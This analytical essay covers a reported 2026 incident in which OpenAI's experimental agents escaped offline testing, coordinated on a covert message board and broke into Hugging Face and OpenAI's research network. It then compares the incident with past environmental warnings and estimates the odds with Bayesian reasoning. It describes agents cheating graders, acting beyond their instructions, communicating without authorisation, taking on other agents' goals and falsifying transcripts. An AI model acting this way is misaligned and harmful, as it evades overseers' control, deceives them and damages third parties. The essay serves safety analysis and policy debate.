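OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the trouble began in May, during the training of experimental models. Agents that should have worked alone and offline found ways to reach the internet and leave messages for one another. Staff noticed some of this late that month, but the people who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know how much it mattered. They fixed the faults they had found, which also wiped the messages, and OpenAI resumed testing the models' hacking ability.

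OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the tests. Some of these were impossible because of mistakes in the test. From 8 July, stuck agents built a new message board and began to work together on ways to cheat. Over the next few days they broke into Hugging Face, and later into part of OpenAI's research network. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI detected unusual activity on 19 July, began stopping the tests and traced the intrusion to its agents the next day.

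OpenAI worked with outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, and gave access to two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Many had already found the answers to their tasks by cheating. They wrongly believed that the grader would check how they had found them, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. OpenAI gave more weight to the agents' search for solutions online as a motive.

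The impossible tasks mattered, since unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. Some agents wrote that the attack was outside their instructions but joined anyway, while others refused.

OpenAI concluded that four kinds of misalignment had contributed: cheating for reward, persisting at tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without authorisation, and taking on other agents' goals. Cheating and unauthorised communication had both become more common during a training run that helped produce the main model. This fits Højmark's finding, though the increase during training does not on its own show what caused it.

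OpenAI also blamed gaps in its own precautions. It had not applied the safeguards that protect its public products, and it calculated that its existing monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in. In later tests, ChatGPT's standard instructions and software made agents over 100 times less likely to compromise computer systems. With the same reduction, about seven of the 700 attackers would still have attacked. The real effect could have been larger, because so few agents might never have found one another.

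The company called the incident a "warning shot" and paused some of its training. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) stressed that the company had missed several earlier signs.

### How good is the evidence from the incident?

The break-in is well established because the victim kept its own records. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The agents' reasons are less certain. METR's team spent only six days at OpenAI, which chose the period they could study and could remove confidential material from their report. The team took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000. They had so much to read that they used AI agents for much of the analysis, and they warned that these agents were often unreliable. METR also said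 that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators had influenced some of its wording, though it stood by its conclusions.

Nobody should repeat the break-in as an experiment, but similar incidents have happened elsewhere. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more cases of agents acting against their developers' or users' intentions, across all the major AI companies. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* reports that Anthropic and Meta later admitted to their own incidents. These cases make it unlikely that the behaviour was limited to one model.

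The incident also partly counters the argument made by Summerfield and colleagues. The tests were artificial, and OpenAI had asked the agents to hack, which made hacking more likely than in ordinary work. But Hugging Face was not part of the exercise, and no researcher had written a story in which attacking it was the only option, so it is now hard to argue that misalignment appears only in stories researchers have made up.

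### Misalignment or bad security?

Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* calls the break-in a textbook example of what people worried about AI had predicted. Training rewarded success, so the agents pursued it in ways their makers never intended.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reached a more guarded conclusion on 21 September. Its brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, calls the incident one of the clearest real-world warnings yet of one route to loss of control. The brief does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen. It adds that stopping these agents doesn't show that people could stop more capable ones.

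In its accompanying press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI said the immediate lesson was that OpenAI had overlooked basic security. Its more serious concern was that current training can give agents goals of their own and lead them to hide what they do. Bengio said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together in a real system.

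Whether people lost control depends on the definition. The Panel's brief defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. OpenAI failed to constrain its agents for more than a week, so a mild version of this arguably happened. By the International AI Safety Report's stricter definition, there was no loss of control, because OpenAI could stop the tests once it knew what was going on.

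The critics Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan take a middle position in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026). They see the incident as mainly a security problem, because known methods of controlling agents would have prevented it. But they don't think those methods will keep working on more capable agents without a lot more research. They expect extra money to do more good in control (safeguards that work even when an agent misbehaves) than in alignment. They admit they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

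Kapoor and Narayanan are somewhat reassured that the agents caused little serious harm and were bad at covering their tracks. They take this as support for their view that dangerous behaviour will become visible while it is still fairly mild. One discovered incident is weak evidence for this, because undiscovered incidents can't be counted. The agents had clumsily falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts that METR examined, and more skilful falsification would be harder to find.

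Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) made the sharpest criticism of the Panel in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, which they wrote because they thought it had been too lenient on OpenAI. They argue that the system did what OpenAI had built it to do. In their view, harmful shortcuts were the natural result of giving agents a fixed goal, leaving them no legitimate way to reach it and not enforcing the rules. They want companies to be liable for such behavior, and they think talk of uncontrollable AI distracts from that liability. CyberScoop reports that 15 state attorneys general had already asked OpenAI for more details and that Alabama had issued a subpoena.

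Tucker and colleagues also object to treating an agent's written reasoning as evidence of its motives, since a language model produces whatever text is plausible in context. That objection is fair for the more colourful messages. But the break-in was an action, and Højmark's team measured whether models broke their promises, regardless of what the models wrote about it.

The critics' account of how the incident happened is closer to the Panel's than they suggest. Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 about agents that take harmful shortcuts to a badly chosen goal, and this behavior counts as misalignment whether or not the company was careless. Carelessness can lead to misalignment, just as a skipped inspection can leave a car with faulty brakes. The critics and the Panel mainly disagree about who should be held responsible, and whether better training, stronger controls or legal liability would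 do most to prevent another incident.

### Was this AI's ozone hole?

The incident resembles the discovery of the ozone hole in some ways. In each case, a danger that scientists had mostly known from theory and laboratory work appeared on a large scale outside the laboratory, and two separate records confirmed it. There had also been earlier signs, but NASA's scientists suspected a faulty instrument, and OpenAI's staff did not pass on what they had seen.

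But the hole was the predicted harm, a loss of ozone, whereas the break-in was at most an early form of the harm that people worried about AI expect. The break-in did limited damage and ended when OpenAI intervened. The hole also came back every spring, and any country with an instrument in Antarctica could measure it, whereas the companies that build AI agents hold most of the evidence about them.

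Unlike the ozone theories, which competed with one another, poor security and misalignment can both be present, so evidence for one is not evidence against the other. Researchers could still measure how much each contributed by running agents in a sealed copy of the test and changing one thing at a time: whether the tasks are possible, how strong the safeguards are, and whether the agent comes from early or late in training. OpenAI's comparison with ChatGPT's safeguards is a start, but outsiders would have to repeat it.

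As evidence of misalignment, the incident is closer to the 1985 ozone paper than to the 1987 flights, because people are still arguing about the cause. As evidence of loss of control, it is weaker still, and might be more like a small local drop in ozone that stopped when somebody closed a factory.

### What would change people's minds?

| Claim | What should move sceptics | What should move the worried |
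|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | Independent laboratories find in finished models, given clear instructions, that training has taught them to favour the grader over their users | Larger training runs produce no such preference, and agents reliably stop when a task is impossible |
| Loss of control | Agents get past the best known safeguards, properly applied, and keep running despite determined efforts to stop them | The safeguards hold in repeated trials against more capable agents that are trying to defeat them |
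| Extinction | A system secures its own computers and money, and several governments working together fail to stop it | Researchers find a way to verify what a system more capable than people will do, and it keeps working as systems improve |

Few informed sceptics still doubt that misaligned behaviour occurs. The remaining dispute is whether training gives models lasting goals or whether they mostly respond to odd tasks and unclear instructions. Højmark's method could help settle this if other companies let outsiders use it on their models.

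Reassuring results are harder to interpret, because a model that has learned to please its grader will also behave well in a test. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic study of Claude Opus 4.8 in which a monitor of internal activity found signs that the model was tracking the grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even when it wrote nothing about grading. Good behaviour alone should therefore not reassure people who are worried about AI risk. But they need to say in advance which measurements would reassure them, or their claim becomes as hard to test as Fisher's unnamed gene.

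Kapoor and Narayanan say known methods would have stopped the July attack, which suggests a clear test for loss of control. If agents defeated those methods at a company that had applied them properly, the argument that loss of control is mainly a matter of basic security would fail. If the methods kept working on much more capable agents, people worried about loss of control would have good reason to lower their estimates of the risk. The July attack is poor evidence either way, because OpenAI had left most of the safeguards off.

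Researchers can safely test only the steps that would have to come before extinction. If AI systems failed at any of these steps, extinction by that route would be less likely. Success at all of them would be alarming, but would not show whether a system that had escaped human control would go on to kill everyone.

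## What can past lags say about a warning that has not reached consensus?

Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 about machines that pursue the wrong purpose. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that machines would resist being switched off, and Dario Amodei and his colleagues described accidents from badly chosen rewards in 2016. By 2026, these warnings were 66, 18 and 10 years old.

| Warning | Years by 2026 | Longer than the lag to first assessed consensus for | Longer than the lag to attribution finding for |
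|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | 10 | Ozone (2), acid rain (9) | None |
| Omohundro, 2008 | 18 | Ozone (2), acid rain (9) | Ozone (14) |
| Wiener, 1960 | 66 | All four (2 to 23) | All four (14 to 39) |

Omohundro's 18 years also equal the time smoking took to reach a first assessed consensus.

The misalignment claim reached that point in 2026. This took 10 years if we count from 2016, about as long as acid rain took, or 66 years if we count from 1960, nearly three times as long as greenhouse warming took. The loss-of-control claim has not clearly reached that point. No assessment body has made an attribution finding about AI, though the UN Panel's September brief on the Hugging Face break-in came closest to one.

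A sceptic might say that a true warning would have reached consensus by now. That argument has some force, and we can use probability theory to calculate how much.

### How much should a long wait lower the odds?

Suppose there are 600 warnings, 300 true and 300 false alarms, with the even split chosen only for illustration. Suppose also that every true warning eventually gets an attribution finding and no false alarm ever does. After some years, the warnings without a finding include all 300 false alarms but only some of the true warnings. A warning picked at random from that group is therefore less likely to be true than one picked from the original 600.

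The four hazards give a rough idea of how many true warnings would still be waiting. After 18 years, three of the four had no attribution finding, which suggests a share of 3/4. But by the same method the share falls to zero after 39 years, as if no true warning could ever take longer than greenhouse warming did. A standard correction for small samples, which goes back to the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, avoids this by adding one to the cases still waiting and two to the total:

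share still waiting = (cases remaining + 1)/(4 + 2).

| Years since warning | Hazards still waiting | Estimated share | True warnings still waiting | False alarms still waiting | Probability that the warning is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 5/6 | 250 | 300 | 45% |
| 18 | 3 | 4/6 | 200 | 300 | 40% |
| 66 | 0 | 1/6 | 50 | 300 | 14% |

The last column divides the true warnings still waiting by all the warnings still waiting. *Bayes' rule* is the general form of this calculation. If *p* is the probability that a warning is true before anyone considers the wait, and *S* is the share of true warnings still waiting, then

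P(true, given no finding yet) = *pS*/(*pS* + 1 − *p*).

Going 10 or 18 years without consensus hardly changes the odds that a warning is true, but going 66 years lowers them a lot. The warning about misalignment is 66 years old only if we count from Wiener in 1960. It has a 14% chance of being true counting from then and a 45% chance counting from 2016. The two calculations differ only in whether Wiener's warning, which was prompted by a draughts program, also covers neural networks.

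Someone could also treat Wiener's article as an earliest suggestion rather than a credible warning. It should then be compared with the lags counted from the earliest suggestions, which were 14, 66, 99 and 118 years. Two of the four hazards took longer than 66 years to reach consensus, so *S* would be 3/6 and the probability 33%.

The calculation also treats AI risk as a single claim. The 14% figure is not a reasonable estimate of the probability of misalignment, because the experiments and the Hugging Face break-in are much better evidence than the length of the wait. If that evidence were 20 times as likely to appear for a true warning as for a false one, it would raise the probability from 14% to 77%.

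We can't judge whether a warning of extinction is true by how long it has gone without an attribution finding. Such a finding requires harm that has already happened, so a true warning would go without one just as long as a false warning. *S* therefore stays at 100%, and a 50% probability that the warning is true stays at 50%.

### All four warnings proved true

The four hazards are in this comparison because the warnings about them were right, so they show only that a true warning can take decades to reach consensus. To judge whether a warning that has gone decades without consensus is probably true, we would also need to know how many false alarms have gone as long without it.

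Adding more famous hazards would not help. The European Environment Agency's 2001 collection covers 14 hazards, including radiation, asbestos and CFCs, but its editors chose cases in which people had ignored a warning that proved right. The editors asked industry representatives for examples of precautions that had turned out to be unnecessary, but received none they considered suitable.

Doctors face the same problem when they screen for a rare disease. Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* explains that even a very accurate test will then produce more false positives than true ones, because so few of the people tested are ill. If only 60 of the 600 imaginary warnings were true, 40 true warnings and 540 false ones would still lack consensus after 18 years. The probability that one of these warnings was true would be 7% instead of 40%.

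According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a book review, Allan Mazur of Syracuse University tried to find the proportion of warnings that are true. He examined 31 public warnings about health from 1948 to 1971, which an earlier researcher had collected whether or not they had proved true, and judged 18 valid and 13 mistaken. Starting from 18 in 31, or 58%, the probability that a warning still without consensus is true falls to 54% after 10 years, 48% after 18 and 19% after 66.

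Mazur also found that warnings were more often right when they came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than when they came from officials or campaigners, and when they appeared on their own rather than when the news was already full of health scares. The amount of hype made no difference. AI warnings do well on the first test, because many come from established researchers, but badly on the second. The warnings Mazur studied were mostly about hazards such as chemicals and drugs, so the proportion he found valid and the signs he identified need not hold for AI.

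### How common are false alarms?

The largest count of false alarms came from researchers who wanted to know whether precaution leads governments to regulate harmless things. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, collected 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. Two of them presented the results again in the European Environment Agency's 2013 volume. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted on the suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that it did not exist. They sorted the 88 as follows:

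| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Evidence still undecided | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Removing one risk would create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The other three false alarms were swine flu, food irradiation and a maize disease. Critics in the 1990s dismissed acid rain, ozone loss and global warming as exaggerated, but all three are among the 28 real risks, so such dismissals are weak evidence that a warning is a false alarm.

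But we can't conclude that only four in 88 warnings prove false. Most of the cases came from a few works by critics of environmental and health scares, so they aren't a fair sample. The definition also leaves out any alarm that governments ignored, however wrong it was. Large studies found no link between the MMR vaccine and autism, yet that scare doesn't count because no government restricted the vaccine. If all 11 unregulated alarms were false, there would be 15 false alarms and 28 real risks. The share of real risks among these 75 cases could then be anywhere from 37% to 80%, depending on how the 32 undecided cases turn out.

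Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, made the more serious criticism that the researchers had called many uncertain risks "real" when nobody had demonstrated any harm. He argued that they had sometimes treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values, or a disputed statistical association as a cause. Criteria like these could classify a nonexistent risk as real, which would help explain why the researchers found so few false alarms.

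In an article on Cambridge Network, the Scientific Alliance, a group opposed to what it saw as excessive precaution, objected to the definition. Its point about alarms that never led to regulation was fair, but it wrongly reported that the researchers had put the MMR vaccine among the undecided cases. Hansen and Tickner admit that others might sort the cases differently. Their review is good evidence that critics often dismiss warnings as false alarms too soon, but it can't provide a reliable starting probability for AI.

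### False alarms can win agreement, or end quickly

The Bayesian calculation assumed that experts never endorse a false alarm, but the swine flu case shows that they sometimes come close to doing so. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill with a new strain of flu, and one died. The virus resembled the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918–19. No new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic, and two theories about flu cycles suggested that one was due. Within two months, experts advising President Ford voted unanimously for vaccinating the whole country.

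A British study of six volunteers and an American study of monkeys then suggested that the virus was mild. Reports of a rare nerve disease among vaccinated people stopped the programme after about 40 million Americans had received the vaccine. The epidemic never came, even though experts had quickly agreed on the warning. Hansen and Tickner still think the decision was defensible given what scientists knew, and the experts had recommended a precaution without claiming to be certain.

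The calculation also assumed that false alarms are never resolved, but some are. Events settled the flu and maize scares within a year. American regulators withdrew approval for irradiated bacon in 1968, and a World Health Organization review in 1981 led to general agreement that irradiated food was safe to eat. If half of all false alarms were refuted within 18 years, 150 would remain alongside 200 true warnings, and the probability that an unresolved warning was true would be 57%. In that case, remaining unresolved for 18 years would count slightly in a warning's favour.

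The survival of the warning about losing control of AI is weaker evidence, because a claim about machines that don't yet exist is hard to refute. The time a warning has gone without consensus means little unless people could have tested the claim in the meantime.

### How AI differs from the four hazards

People were already smoking cigarettes, burning coal and spraying CFCs when scientists warned about them, but the AI systems that might escape human control are still being built. Most of the 18 years since Omohundro's paper passed before anyone had an AI agent worth testing, so the missing finding is weaker evidence against his warning than the calculation suggests. But his warning is also vaguer than the earlier ones. Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina knew exactly what a CFC molecule was, whereas nobody knows how future AI systems will work, and developers could still change the design.

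AI also changes much faster than lakes or the climate. The best score on FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026). This speed could shorten the lag, because researchers can run an experiment in days and a new model may soon provide a clearer result. The UN Panel published its brief on the Hugging Face break-in about two months after the event. But fast progress also makes findings go out of date. If the length of software tasks that AI can complete kept doubling every seven months, it would double 24 times in the 14 years scientists took to reach an attribution finding on ozone, a nearly 17-million-fold increase. The trend is unlikely to last that long, but a panel that took 14 years would still be reporting on obsolete technology.

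Outside researchers could interview smokers and measure lakes without a company's permission. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI points out that government experts mostly see the AI test results that developers choose to share, and that companies largely design the safety tests. Private firms produced 91% of notable models in 2025. Relying on companies for evidence could make a real danger take longer to confirm. But AI companies have published some of the most alarming evidence about their own products, whereas cigarette makers paid to make the harm from smoking seem uncertain.

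Reassuring results also settle less for AI than they did for irradiated food, because some models can recognise a test.

The most important difference between extinction and past hazards is that nobody could learn from an extinction afterwards, whereas the ozone hole alarmed scientists while there was still time to phase out CFCs. An assessment body could at most affirm the danger of extinction in advance, as the Charney group did for greenhouse warming. Governments that waited for an attribution finding would never get one. But the impossibility of later evidence also means the warning can't be refuted, so that impossibility isn't by itself a reason to believe the warning.

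### Should governments wait for better evidence?

The UN Panel calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". Governments need evidence to make good decisions about AI, but by the time they have it, it may be too late to act. Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "do not wait" at the report's launch (UN News, 2026).

The Panel considers the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable", mainly because better measurement could bring the evidence sooner. It wants tests in which AI agents carry out realistic work, methods for inspecting the inner workings of models, and monitoring after release. The European Union will require providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. These reports could supply evidence about AI as the rain-collecting stations did about acid rain, but unlike the stations' measurements, they would depend on providers to report their own incidents.

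Another approach is to estimate the damage before it happens. For years, the US government has required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. Researchers could estimate what a given disaster would cost even while they disagree about how likely it is.

Such estimates would show how much the disputed probability matters. Suppose a precaution would halve the chance of a disaster. If that chance is 45%, the precaution is worth taking if the disaster would do damage of at least 4.4 times the precaution's cost. If the chance is 14%, the damage would have to be at least 14 times the cost. A cheap precaution against an enormous harm easily meets both conditions, so the argument over starting dates hardly matters. For an expensive precaution, that argument could decide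 whether it is worth taking.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) would rely less on forecasts. They expect AI to transform society, but at a pace set mainly by how fast people and organisations can change. They also expect very capable models to remain widely available, so society cannot rely only on making models behave well and limiting who has them. They call resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, the most neglected defence. Better computer security, for example, would help against criminals and careless companies as well as an AI system that is out of control, so it is worth having even if the warnings about AI are wrong.

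They still want early warnings, so they plan to use long, open-ended projects to test repeatedly whether AI can automate AI research, as many forecasts of explosive progress assume it will. In their first results, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents had written.

Their case is strong for harms that societies can survive, but it depends on their forecast that change will be slow enough for defences to keep up. In September 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan admitted that they had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in fields such as cybersecurity, and they identified cyberattacks as an urgent risk because agents can carry them out on their own. Slow-moving organisations don't hold back an agent that acts without them, and OpenAI's slowness gave its agents more time at Hugging Face. Societies can't recover from extinction, though resilience could make some of the steps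 towards it harder.
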